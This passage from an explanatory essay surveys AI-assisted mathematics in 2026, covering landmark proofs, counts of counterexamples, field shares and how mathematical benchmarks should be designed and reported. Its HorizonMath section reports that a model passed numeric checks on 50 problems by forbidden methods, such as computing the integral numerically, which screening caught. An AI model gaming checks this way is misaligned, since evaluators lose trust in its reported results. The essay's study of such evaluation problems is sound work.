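One example is the search for Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians believe that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4, but until August 2026 they had no example for 12 of those sizes below 2,000, the smallest of which was 668. On 12 August Alpöge and two colleagues, assisted by Claude, announced examples for all 12. A computer can check the smallest one almost instantly by comparing its 222,778 pairs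 of rows. But there are 2^446,224 ways to fill a table of that size, far too many to try at random, so someone has to choose a special structure that makes the search manageable.

People made that choice in the search for elliptic curves of high rank. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, and mathematicians want to know its rational points, the solutions in which x and y are fractions. Drawing lines through known points gives new ones. The rank is roughly the number of independent points needed to reach all the others this way. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily high.

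Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. According to Quanta Magazine, Zev Klagsbrun, who had computing power and could write fast code, persuaded him to resume the search in 2019. They found a curve of rank at least 29 in August 2024.

In August 2026 Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days, as Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's entry for the second curve, *curve #302*, lists 31 points. Anyone can check that they satisfy the equation, and a standard calculation shows that they are independent. The record lasted less than two months. On 17 October theHigherGeometer reported a curve of rank at least 32, and Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li (2026) give the points in *Rank ≥ 32*.

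In November, Quanta Magazine described the race to find elliptic curves with more independent points as a sign of AI's current limits. AI-assisted searches had raised the record from 29 points to 32, but with a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. Mathematicians start with a higher-dimensional object whose slices are elliptic curves that already have many independent points, then look for a slice with even more. The models made this search much faster, but there is no sign that they found a better way to search.

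Comparing Claude's few days with the 18 years between ranks 28 and 29 exaggerates the difference, because very few people were searching during those years. Alpöge and Howell also knew the field well, although Bischoff describes their prompt as relatively simple.

### Whether AI mainly finds counterexamples

A run of disproofs in the summer of 2026 gave many people the impression that AI mainly finds counterexamples. After the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures were disproved, two more followed in late July, one of them 153 years old, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The impression is plausible because a proof must cover every case, while finding a counterexample takes only "permission to keep guessing until you have it", according to The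 Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*.

Guessing alone would not have found the Jacobian counterexample. The conjecture says that a map given by polynomials must have a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space, is a nonzero constant. Alpöge and Claude's counterexample consists of three polynomials in three variables, of degree up to 7. Each such polynomial has up to 120 coefficients, so even if every coefficient were −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10^171 combinations. Tao considered it "highly unlikely" that brute force had found the counterexample.

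Simple counts also contradict the belief. djbinder compared AI results with a decade of human results on the 300 open problems that papers mention most. Leech and colleagues counted the counterexamples in OpenAI's October release, as did the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026). Jin and colleagues recorded which conjectures turned out to be false in papers with a substantive AI contribution.

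| Results | Counterexamples or disproofs |
|---|---|
| AI results on 300 prominent problems (djbinder) | About 20% |
| Human results on the same problems over ten years (djbinder) | About 25% |
| OpenAI's October release (Leech and colleagues) | 78 of 372 (21%) |
| The same release, from a keyword search of the abstracts (机器之心) | About 50 of 372 (13%) |
| Fully resolved problems in papers with substantive AI use (Jin and colleagues) | 181 of 510 (35%) |

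Proofs outnumber disproofs in every row. The keyword search probably missed counterexamples whose abstracts used other words. Jin and colleagues' figure may be higher because people chose minor conjectures, which have had less testing and are probably more often false.

These percentages depend partly on how many of the conjectures are false, so none of them directly measures whether a model is better at disproving than at proving. Suppose that 21 per cent of a model's results are disproofs. If 10 per cent of the conjectures it tried are false, it resolves false ones at 2.4 times the rate of true ones, but if 30 per cent are false, it resolves them at only 0.6 times the rate. djbinder's comparison partly avoids this problem because people and models worked on the same list, although the models could only try what people had left open. The comparison does not support the idea that AI specialises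 in counterexamples.

It might still be true, more narrowly, that models are especially good at constructing objects. Constructions can support or prove a statement as well as refute one. For example, each new Hadamard matrix supports the conjecture about them. One of OpenAI's August results shows that a certain Ramsey number grows faster than exponentially, which means that the links of very large networks can be coloured with k colours without forming a triangle of a single colour. Counts of counterexamples leave out these constructions, so they can't settle whether models are especially good at constructing objects.

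### How the results are spread over fields

Jin and colleagues' survey of papers from March to August 2026 shows large differences between fields.

| Field | Papers | With substantive AI use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | 305 | 40 | 13.1% |
| Combinatorics | 3,382 | 397 | 11.7% |
| Number theory | 1,698 | 135 | 8.0% |
| Algebraic geometry | 1,462 | 95 | 6.5% |
| Geometric topology | 569 | 31 | 5.4% |
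| Partial differential equations | 3,035 | 67 | 2.2% |
| Numerical analysis | 2,195 | 42 | 1.9% |

These figures show where mathematicians reported using AI. Jin and colleagues point out that the models may suit some fields better, but fields also differ in their customs, in how readily people disclose AI use and in who tried the tools first. Their data can't separate these explanations. Combinatorics also has the advantage of long public lists of short questions, including many of the Erdős problems.

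Partial differential equations have one of the lowest shares in the table, even though the field includes the Navier–Stokes proof. Geometric topology is close to the average of 5.2 per cent for all papers, although Liu expected models to do badly there because the arguments rely on pictures. A low share is therefore weak evidence that models are bad at a field.

Lean has also affected which fields have AI results. In May, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Castelvecchi that "there's only a handful of problems you can formalize". So until AI formalized much more of mathematics in the autumn, systems that had to write their proofs in Lean had little chance in many fields, however good they were at mathematics.

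OpenAI's October release did not depend on Lean, and its results cover 17 fields, according to 机器之心. Number theory accounts for 31 of the 372 results, so the models can do more than combinatorics. But readers can't compare success rates between fields, because OpenAI published only the total number of problems it tried, not the number in each field.

### Long technical proofs

A long proof gives a model more chances to go wrong. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being correct and errors are independent, a 100-step proof has a 37 per cent chance of being free of errors, and a 1,000-step proof has a 0.004 per cent chance. If a checker catches every faulty step and the model can retry it, the model needs only about 1,010 attempts at individual steps, on average, to complete the 1,000-step proof.

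This is why checking matters so much in long proofs. In Danus, a harness that Liu describes, a group of agents shares a store of facts they have verified, so that later steps rest on sound ones. Lean verifies steps more reliably than the agents do. Checking doesn't determine which approach to try, though, and a model may still spend days on one that leads nowhere.

In May 2026 models could produce proofs of at most three or four pages, according to Castelvecchi. Luong thought Google's internal models might soon reach ten pages, but said they could not yet produce a hundred. On 23 August Alpöge posted a 108-page manuscript that an internal version of Claude had produced under his direction. It answers Heinz Hopf's 1947 question of whether the six-dimensional sphere can have a complex structure, meaning a consistent way to describe it with complex-number coordinates. Boris Alexeev has formalized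 the proof in Lean. OpenAI's 199-page proof about the zeta function followed in October.

### Explaining a proof

Models are less reliable at explaining mathematics than at proving it. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that one could check the counterexample, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Tao later explained the counterexample. *First Proof Second Batch* reports that exposition was a weakness in First Proof in June, and it was also a weakness in October.

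One likely reason is that a computer can check whether a proof is correct but has no comparable test for clarity, so developers have a much better training signal for correctness. People also have to understand a proof before they can judge how well it is explained.

Models can write proofs that teach people something, but not reliably. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues used systems built on Gemini to prove a simple case of a result in algebraic geometry. Vakil told Quanta Magazine that the proof was "very elegant, correct, beautifully written". It revealed a structure that showed them how the general argument should work.

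Explanation matters more as proofs become easier to generate. In April, according to *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*, Tao divided the work into generating, verifying and digesting a proof, which he compared to gathering, cleaning and cooking food. Generating proofs used to be the slowest part, but he thinks the slowest part is now digesting them.

### Theories and good questions

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto argues that finding the right statement is often harder than proving it. If so, a model that could prove any true statement people gave it would still do only part of a mathematician's work, and perhaps the easier part.

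In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) calls one of his own two best theorems "shockingly easy to prove". Once the preliminaries are right, the proof takes a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory, and the preliminaries are even easier. His achievement was seeing what to define and what to ask. If a test gave a model the finished definitions and the statement, the theorem would look like an exercise.

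The reply to Litt is that hardly anyone has measured how well models formulate or choose problems. First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős both give the model a question that a person has written. Jin and colleagues found 1,225 papers in which AI helped to construct proofs and only 146 in which it helped to formulate problems, but this may be because mathematicians rarely ask for help with formulating them. Mark Sellke of OpenAI, an experienced user, told Castelvecchi in May that choosing problems is a judgement call that people will make "for a while", but he did not base this forecast on a test.

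The value of a question is also hard to grade. A proof is right or wrong when it appears, but mathematicians may need years to see how useful a good definition is.

The few known cases are ambiguous. In October 2025 five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to study the ways of reordering a deck of cards. They were looking for Bruhat intervals, which are sections of the network of reorderings, that score highly on a measure of complexity. AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of code, and Jordan Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. The team then realised that the intervals contained enormous hypercubes (cubes in many dimensions), which nobody had looked for in 50 years of work on the subject. This case is ambiguous because AlphaEvolve produced the intervals, but people recognised the pattern and its importance.

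As an example of theory building, Liu reports that Pharos, a harness for teams of agents, created a framework that unifies two problems. He chose this case to present his own group's system, so it shows that AI systems can do this, but not that they commonly do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis may contain far more new theory, but mathematicians are still working out what is in it.

Litt told Castelvecchi in May that he was puzzled by how little the models had discovered, given their superhuman knowledge of the literature and strong reasoning. "We don't know what makes a human mathematician good at math," he said. The models made major discoveries within months. That resolves his puzzle about what they can prove, but nearly all the discoveries settled questions that people had already asked. In an interview with Epoch AI, Litt suggested that AI's mathematical abilities could stay uneven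 for a long time.

### How the profile changed during 2026

Many limits that experts described in the first half of the year were out of date by the end of it.

| Limit | When it applied | What happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous solutions were short and mostly used standard techniques | January | Problem 1196 in April, unit distances in May |
| Proofs had at most three or four pages | May | 108 pages in August, 199 in October |
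| Few problems could be stated in Lean | May | AI formalized the classification of finite simple groups in November |
| There were few major discoveries | May | The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs |
| Exposition was weak | June | Still weak in October |
| People chose the questions | May | Still mostly true, with no systematic test |

Gowers's own judgements changed just as fast. In May he had GPT-5.5 Pro work on a problem for less than two hours, and rated the result as "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD", according to Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026). In August he wrote that OpenAI's new model had solved a problem in Ramsey theory that he had not necessarily expected to see solved in his lifetime. Only the first model was on public sale, so the difference reflects access as well as three months of progress. A mathematician who tried a public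 model in August could have seen it fail on problems that the companies' internal models were already able to solve.

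## How an evaluation should allow for uneven ability

When a model is much better at some kinds of task than at others, its overall score on a test depends on how many tasks of each kind the test contains. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the shares of the different kinds, and s₁, s₂ and so on the model's success rates on them. Then

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

A model's overall score depends on its success rate on each type of problem and on the task mix, which is the share of each type in the test. The people who build the test choose the mix, and their choice can decide which of two models scores higher. Suppose model A solves 40 per cent of problems that ask for an object a computer can check and 2 per cent of problems that need a lot of theory, while model B solves 20 per cent and 10 per cent respectively.

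| Task mix | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% constructions, 20% theory | 32.4% | 18% |
| 10% constructions, 90% theory | 5.8% | 11% |

A's score in the top row is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 2 = 32.4. The two models tie when constructions make up two-sevenths of the test, about 29 per cent, and A scores higher when the share is larger. Both models try the same problems under the same conditions, so a test can treat them equally and still rank them wrongly for a particular mathematician.

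### Choosing the problems and reporting the results

Organisers should therefore state which population of problems a score represents. GPT-6 Astra's 3 per cent on FrontierMath Erdős, for example, applies to the open Erdős problems that Bloom finds hardest and most interesting, and is weak evidence about open problems in general.

They should also fix the list before testing anything, because later changes can alter the score. FrontierMath: Open Problems is Epoch AI's collection of unsolved research problems, which had 50 at the end of July 2026. According to the change log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI removed one problem in March, after an AI-generated solution already existed, because no solution would have been publishable in its own right. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced the first solution it credited to AI, which settled a 2019 conjecture by Will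 Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to prove it and failed. Epoch AI removed that problem too in July, because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. Both decisions may be right, but people look harder at a problem once somebody has solved it, so removals of this kind will tend to lower the count of AI successes.

A change in how solutions are labelled can also raise the number credited to AI without any new proofs. Until September, Epoch AI credited AI with a solution only if the system had worked autonomously, and credited people with all the others. It then added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and suggested counting these as AI solutions when an analysis needs a yes-or-no answer.

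Results for each kind of problem are more useful than a total. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems. Ten have known solutions and are used to calibrate the test, while the other 103 were unsolved when the team chose them. The best system, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, solved 13 problems, or 11.5 per cent. It solved seven of the ten calibration problems but only six of the 103 unsolved ones, or 5.8 per cent. If half the problems had been calibration problems, the same two rates would have given a total of about 38 per cent.

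A reader who has the separate rates can weight them by the mix of problems in her own work instead of the test's mix. No single mix would suit everyone. In a commentary for Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Bloom writes that mathematical tastes differ widely, even among the three members of the editorial board that approved the problems.

Reweighting makes a score more relevant but often less precise. Suppose the success rates of models A and B come from 400 constructions and 100 theory problems. If theory makes up 90 per cent of a mathematician's work, each theory problem solved adds 0.9 percentage points to the reweighted score and each construction adds 0.025, so one lucky theory proof counts as much as 36 constructions. B's lead of 5.2 points has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could be luck. A test meant for theorists needs many theory problems, because reweighting cannot make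 up for having too few.

Reweighting also can't make up for a success rate that nobody has measured. If no test covers half of a mathematician's work, such as choosing questions and definitions, a model that solves 32.4 per cent of the other half could have an overall success rate anywhere between 16 and 66 per cent.

### Tests that need a checkable object

Every evaluation format excludes some kinds of mathematics, so it partly determines the mix of tasks before anyone chooses a problem. HorizonMath, for example, accepts only three types of answer, all of which a program can check.

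In the first type, the model has to find an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can only calculate approximately. One problem asks for the value of a complicated integral from a paper on spinors (objects that physicists use to describe electrons), which is about 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro found the formula

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits.

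Other problems require the model to improve on a published record. For example, it might have to find seven rows of six whole numbers, each row increasing from zero, such that all 105 differences between numbers in the same row are distinct. The largest number in the best published arrangement is 112, so the model has to find an arrangement whose largest number is 111 or less.

In the remaining problems, the model must find an object that may not exist. A Latin square of order 10 is a ten-by-ten grid with each digit once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces all 100 ordered pairs of digits. Nobody knows whether three such squares can all be orthogonal to one another. If they can't, the problem is impossible, and even a model that proved this would get no credit.

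The checks are easy to run but need careful rules. HorizonMath accepts a formula if it matches the known value to 20 decimal places (or fewer, if fewer are known), which is strong evidence that the formula is correct but not proof. A model could pass this check by calculating the integral numerically, so a language model screens each answer for forbidden methods. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, gave ten acceptable solutions and another 50 that matched the numbers but broke the rules. Without the screening, its score would have been 53 per cent instead of 9 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the screening model can reject valid answers and accept forbidden ones.

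FrontierMath: Open Problems uses a separate program to check solutions to each problem. Mathematicians propose problems that have resisted serious attempts, and the editorial board sorts them into four tiers, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Epoch AI acknowledges that this format favours constructions and algorithms, mostly in combinatorics and number theory, and leaves out very many important questions. It also says that AI may be especially well suited to the kinds of problems the format favours. If so, success rates on these two tests will be higher than on research as a whole. But including impossible problems lowers the rates, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

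### Tests that need a formal statement

Tests based on Lean can include general theorems, which are most of what mathematicians try to prove. A model is also allowed to prove the negation of a conjecture, so a false conjecture is still a fair problem. The exception, as Adamczewski and Bloom note, is a conjecture that Lean's axioms can neither prove nor disprove.

The format leaves out questions that are hard to state with Mathlib's definitions, which may exclude the theory-heavy fields where models do worse. It also gives no credit for a reduction. If a model proved that an Erdős conjecture implies the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers, many mathematicians would consider that a definitive result on the Erdős conjecture, but FrontierMath Erdős would count it as a failure.

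Gaps in Mathlib and the work of formalization also lower scores. Epoch AI avoided Lean for FrontierMath: Open Problems partly to measure mathematical ability separately from skill at formalization. This effect is shrinking as AI systems formalize more of the literature. If Epoch AI repeated FrontierMath Erdős in 2027 with a larger Mathlib, some of the improvement would come from the library, so organisers should record which version of Mathlib they used.

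### Tests that mark only the answer

The original FrontierMath has several hundred unpublished problems, each with a definite answer, such as a number. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is at research level. A typical problem in the lower tiers takes a specialist several hours.

When a test grades only final answers, a model gets full marks for a correct answer even if it noticed a pattern in small cases and guessed the rest. A mathematician who did the same would have a conjecture and still need a proof. Scores are therefore higher than they would be if the model had to prove its answers. Such tests also leave out problems whose whole difficulty is the proof, because a model that guesses whether a statement is true has an even chance of being right.

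Mistakes in the answer key have the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. The change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says 338 problems remain. Epoch AI had therefore found errors in 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 per cent. If every error caused the test to reject a correct answer, a perfect model could have scored only 58 per cent on the old version.

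### What happens when a test becomes too easy

When FrontierMath appeared, Epoch AI reported that the leading models solved less than 2 per cent of its problems. By September 2026 the best score was 94 per cent, according to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. On 12 September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining problem in Tier 4 and that Epoch AI now considered the tier saturated.

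A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. A score of 94 per cent leaves at most about 20 of the 338 problems unsolved, and a few faulty problems among those 20 could hide any real difference between two models. A score of 97 per cent might come from a model far better than Astra or from one only slightly better.

A model can saturate a benchmark without having mastered research mathematics. Astra saturated Tier 4 but resolved only two of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős within the budget. Tier 4 remains useful for testing weaker models, such as small or open-weight ones, and as a minimum standard.

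FrontierMath: Open Problems can't become saturated in the same way, because Epoch AI retires each problem once it is solved. But this means Epoch AI publishes no percentage for individual systems. The list also gets harder as the easier problems are solved, so a new model could be much better than its predecessor and still solve fewer of the remaining problems. Epoch AI presents the collection as "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions, and readers can see what share of a known list has been solved. But the website has not displayed failed AI attempts since June 2026, so readers can't tell how many tries each solution took. Organisers can keep both kinds of information by reporting every model's results on a frozen copy of the list as well as on the current one.

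### Why tests can underestimate a model

Small token budgets are one cause. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of about 37,000 tokens per problem on HorizonMath. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that the average result in OpenAI's October release took 1 to 20 million tokens, or 27 to 540 times as many. FrontierMath: Open Problems allows a model a million tokens per run, while the Navier–Stokes proof used 130 billion. A reader's comment on Woit's blog post *A Modest Proposal* (2026) quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that nobody is likely to know the limits of current models because measuring them is too expensive.

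A higher token limit doesn't help if the model stops early. On HorizonMath, GPT-5.6 Sol already used more tokens on the problems it failed, averaging about 40,000 for wrong answers and about 18,000 for right ones. A model may need a harness that prompts it to continue working if it is to use a larger budget well.

A poor harness can also hold a model back, as MerLean may have done to Astra in First Proof's October batch. But a more elaborate harness is not always better. Neither subagents nor a large library of papers had improved accuracy on the integer-sequence conjectures in *OEIS Open*. Adamczewski and Bloom still gave their agent both, in case future models could make better use of them.

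Impossible problems also lower scores. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that 10 to 40 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems have no solution that the checkers could accept. Out of 50 problems, that leaves 30 to 45 that a model could solve. A model that solved ten would score 20 per cent on the full list, but 22 to 33 per cent on the solvable part. Epoch AI has since removed an algebra problem about Littlewood–Richardson coefficients because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed. Even a careful organiser can't remove every impossible problem, because identifying them would often require settling the underlying mathematical questions.

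Organisers can make failures more informative by running a sample of the problems at several budgets. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the published score is well below what the model can do.

### Best scores and dependable scores

When Astra solved the last unsolved problem in Tier 4, every problem there had been solved at least once by some model. This best score doesn't mean that any single model would solve them all if tested again. A dependable score counts only the problems that a model gets right every time.

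Epoch AI runs each model four times on FrontierMath: Open Problems, and a problem counts as solved if at least one run produces a solution that is accepted and confirmed. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving a problem on each run, and the runs are independent, it has a 76 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once but a 0.8 per cent chance of solving it all four times.

Adamczewski and Bloom's repeated attempts at FrontierMath Erdős show the same difference. Astra's best score was five conjectures, but it solved only two of them consistently.

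The score that matters depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. A mathematician who wants a Lean proof can run the model four times and keep any proof that Lean accepts, so the best score of the four is the right guide, provided she counts the cost of all four runs. If she asks whether a lemma is already in the literature, or which of two definitions will work better, she has no such check and needs a model that is usually right the first time.

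### Proposed standards for reporting

Several groups have proposed what people should disclose when they publish mathematics done with AI. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* grew out of a September 2025 conference with about 60 participants from ten countries, and it covers the whole profession, from individual authors to governments. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* is narrower and addresses AI companies. It comes from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study. OpenAI had approached some of the group's nine members about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead and accept no payment for the work. The table compares both documents with what OpenAI disclosed in its October release.

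| Subject | Leiden Declaration (June 2026) | Advisory group (September 2026) | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | A section on tools and resources in each paper | Time and estimated cost for each result | Estimates in terms of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Prompts | No specific request | For each result | For ten of the 372 results |
| Failures | No request | Number of comparable problems tried without success, and how the lab chose the problems | A total of about 4,000 problems tried |
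| Formal proofs | Where feasible and appropriate | As far as possible, with a file for Comparator | For about 42% of the results at first |
| Place of publication | Peer-reviewed journals and similar venues | A scholarly repository that no AI lab controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository |

The advisory group's standard is better for judging ability because it calls for reporting failures. The declaration reflects the state of AI in May 2026, before companies were releasing hundreds of results, and focuses more on credit, peer review and the independence of mathematicians. It goes further than the advisory group on those subjects, for example by calling for human authors to take responsibility for every citation.

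Neither document calls for success rates by kind of problem or for the number of runs on each problem. The advisory group's request about failures also depends on which problems count as "of comparable difficulty", and a lab may not be able to tell in advance how hard an open problem is. A list of every problem tried would let other people judge which ones are comparable.

Peter Woit of Columbia University wants mathematicians who use AI agents to describe their set-up as well as the outcome, as experimental scientists have to, so that others can adopt and improve their methods. One reader objected that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody expects people to reproduce a flash of inspiration. Woit replied that reproducibility was not his concern, and that the community needs to know how the new tools get their results in order to deal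 with them.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reproducibility: rechecking a formal proof, rerunning the process that produced it, and reconstructing the argument independently. Rechecking is enough to establish the theorem, but to estimate how often a system succeeds, somebody has to rerun the process, which requires the prompts, the harness and the budget. Jiang and colleagues therefore want evaluations to assess the whole recorded workflow, including any help from people, instead of only the final answer.

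A report on an evaluation should state at least:

- which population of problems the test represents, who chose them, and when the list became final
- the number of problems tried and solved for each kind, along with the shares behind any overall score
- what the format excludes, and roughly how many problems may be faulty or impossible
- the model, harness and library versions, the budget for each problem, and the total cost including failures
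- the number of runs per problem, how many problems the model solved at least once, and how many it solved every time
- every later change to the problems, answers or labels, with the scores before and after it

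## Whether selection can explain the large results of 2026

The best evidence of AI's mathematical ability is a handful of results on problems that specialists had studied for decades. The companies that produced them also failed at many other problems, and until October they rarely said how many. So the successes are a poor guide to how often AI succeeds, but the problems it solved were still hard.

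### The landmark results

In May an internal OpenAI model, which eWeek describes as general-purpose, disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, and Gowers and other outside mathematicians checked the proof. In April Bloom had included the conjecture in a posted list of the ten Erdős problems he considered most important, according to *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August note by the AI evaluation group METR. So the problem's reputation does not depend on the publicity that followed the disproof.

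OpenAI lists five papers by other people that followed from this work. One disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which said that as a set of numbers gets larger, at least one of two counts, its different sums of pairs or its different products of pairs, must grow almost as fast as the square of the set's size. The numbers from 1 to 100 have only 199 different sums but thousands of different products, while the first 100 powers of two have 199 products but thousands of sums.

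In July Alpöge and Claude disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Stephen Smale had put the conjecture on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. Anyone with a computer algebra program can check a counterexample of this kind by confirming that the map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse.

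OpenAI's ten results of August came from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, which also wrote a Lean proof for each. The company called them "a selection" and said that each resolves a long-standing problem or makes substantial progress on one, so not all ten are complete solutions. One result concerns groups, which are systems of operations that one can combine and undo, like the turns of a Rubik's cube. A group is sofic if reorderings of finite sets can imitate its operations as closely as one likes. The model constructed the first group known not to be sofic. Another result gives the largest volume in every dimension (4.5 in the plane) of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only grid point inside it.

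The most important result of OpenAI's October release concerned the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The zeros that matter have a real part between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that it is always exactly 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in thin regions along the edges of this strip, which get narrower as the imaginary part grows. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. As Leech and colleagues explain, this implies that the number of primes below x differs from the predicted number by at most roughly x^(7/8), which is about 10^21 for x = 10^24. The Riemann hypothesis would lower this bound to roughly the square root of x, or 10^12.

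An outsider repeated the Lean check of this proof, and number theorists worked through the argument. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that "the vast majority of consequences of RH already follow" from the weaker result.

The full hypothesis took AI two publicly known attempts. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how a staff member, a non-mathematician according to METR's note, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude failed, but it improved a long-standing lower bound on the share of zeros that obey the hypothesis. Alpöge released the complete proof 102 days after that post. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that the result was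 joint and that Claude did most of the later work.

The proof's 17 million lines are probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Nobody has read them all, so confidence in the proof depends on software. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two separate tools to confirm that the theorem is the standard Mathlib statement of the hypothesis. They then ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. The developers of two of these checkers have formally proved, assuming set theory, that an invalid proof can never pass. The checks used an exported copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

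Four days after the Riemann proof, OpenAI settled how fast a computer can multiply two large matrices (tables of numbers). The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices. By 1990 people had lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.3755. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it by a total of 0.0024, to 2.3713. In October OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4 (2.25), a drop about 50 times as large as those six improvements combined.

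*Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the method and gave an explicit algorithm that same month. OpenAI's 111-page paper of 24 November then proved that no method can do better. Maier (2026) points out in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that this refutes the old conjecture that multiplying matrices takes hardly longer than writing down their entries. The Lean proof covers the exponent but not everything else in the paper. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of that proof that passed two different checkers.

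### What hidden failures can change

In medicine, selection can create false discoveries. If researchers test 20 useless drugs, and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work, then on average one will appear to work. A journal that publishes only that trial misleads its readers. But the validity of a proof does not depend on how other attempts went. Even if OpenAI had failed on 10,000 other problems in May, its disproof of the unit distance conjecture would still be valid.

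Selection can still mislead to some extent when the check is unreliable. If referees wrongly accept one faulty proof in 100, a company that sends them 1,000 faulty proofs will get about ten acceptances. A few of the October results without Lean proofs could be such errors. The landmark results are much less likely to be wrong. Lean has checked most of them, anyone can recompute the Jacobian counterexample, and other mathematicians have built on the unit distance proof and would probably have found a serious mistake.

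Luck is not a plausible explanation either, because failed attempts cost money. If the August model had a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would have needed about ten million attempts to get ten results. At $200 an attempt, which is the most natural reading of OpenAI's figure for successful attempts, those would have cost $2 billion. A writer at Understanding AI guessed that the true success rate was at most 1 to 5 per cent. At that rate, ten results would take at least 200 attempts and cost at least $40,000.

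A success rate of even 1 per cent would be impressive on these problems. OpenAI, quoted by Willison, describes them as having seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade", and few mathematicians could seriously attempt 100 such problems in a lifetime. But the cost of a solution includes the failed attempts, so if each attempt costs $200 and 1 per cent succeed, each solution costs $20,000 on average.

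Selection could also work through the choice of problems. Among hundreds of famous problems, a few may have fairly easy solutions that everyone has missed, and a company that tries them all will find those few. The October proof about the zeta function partly fits this description, because it needed no new concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". But the proof is 199 pages long and relies partly on techniques that Dunn and Radziwiłł pioneered. If the people who knew those techniques best did not see how to combine them, the problem was not easy in any ordinary sense.

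Overlooked easy solutions also become a less convincing explanation as AI systems solve more problems. It would not be surprising if one of 100 famous problems had an easy solution that mathematicians had missed, but it would be very strange if dozens did.

Mathematicians' own record has the same bias, since they publish the theorems they prove and not the problems they fail to solve. If people learned that Andrew Wiles had failed at 50 other problems, few would think less of his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but some might become less confident that he would solve the next problem he tried.

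### Counts on lists that AI did not shape

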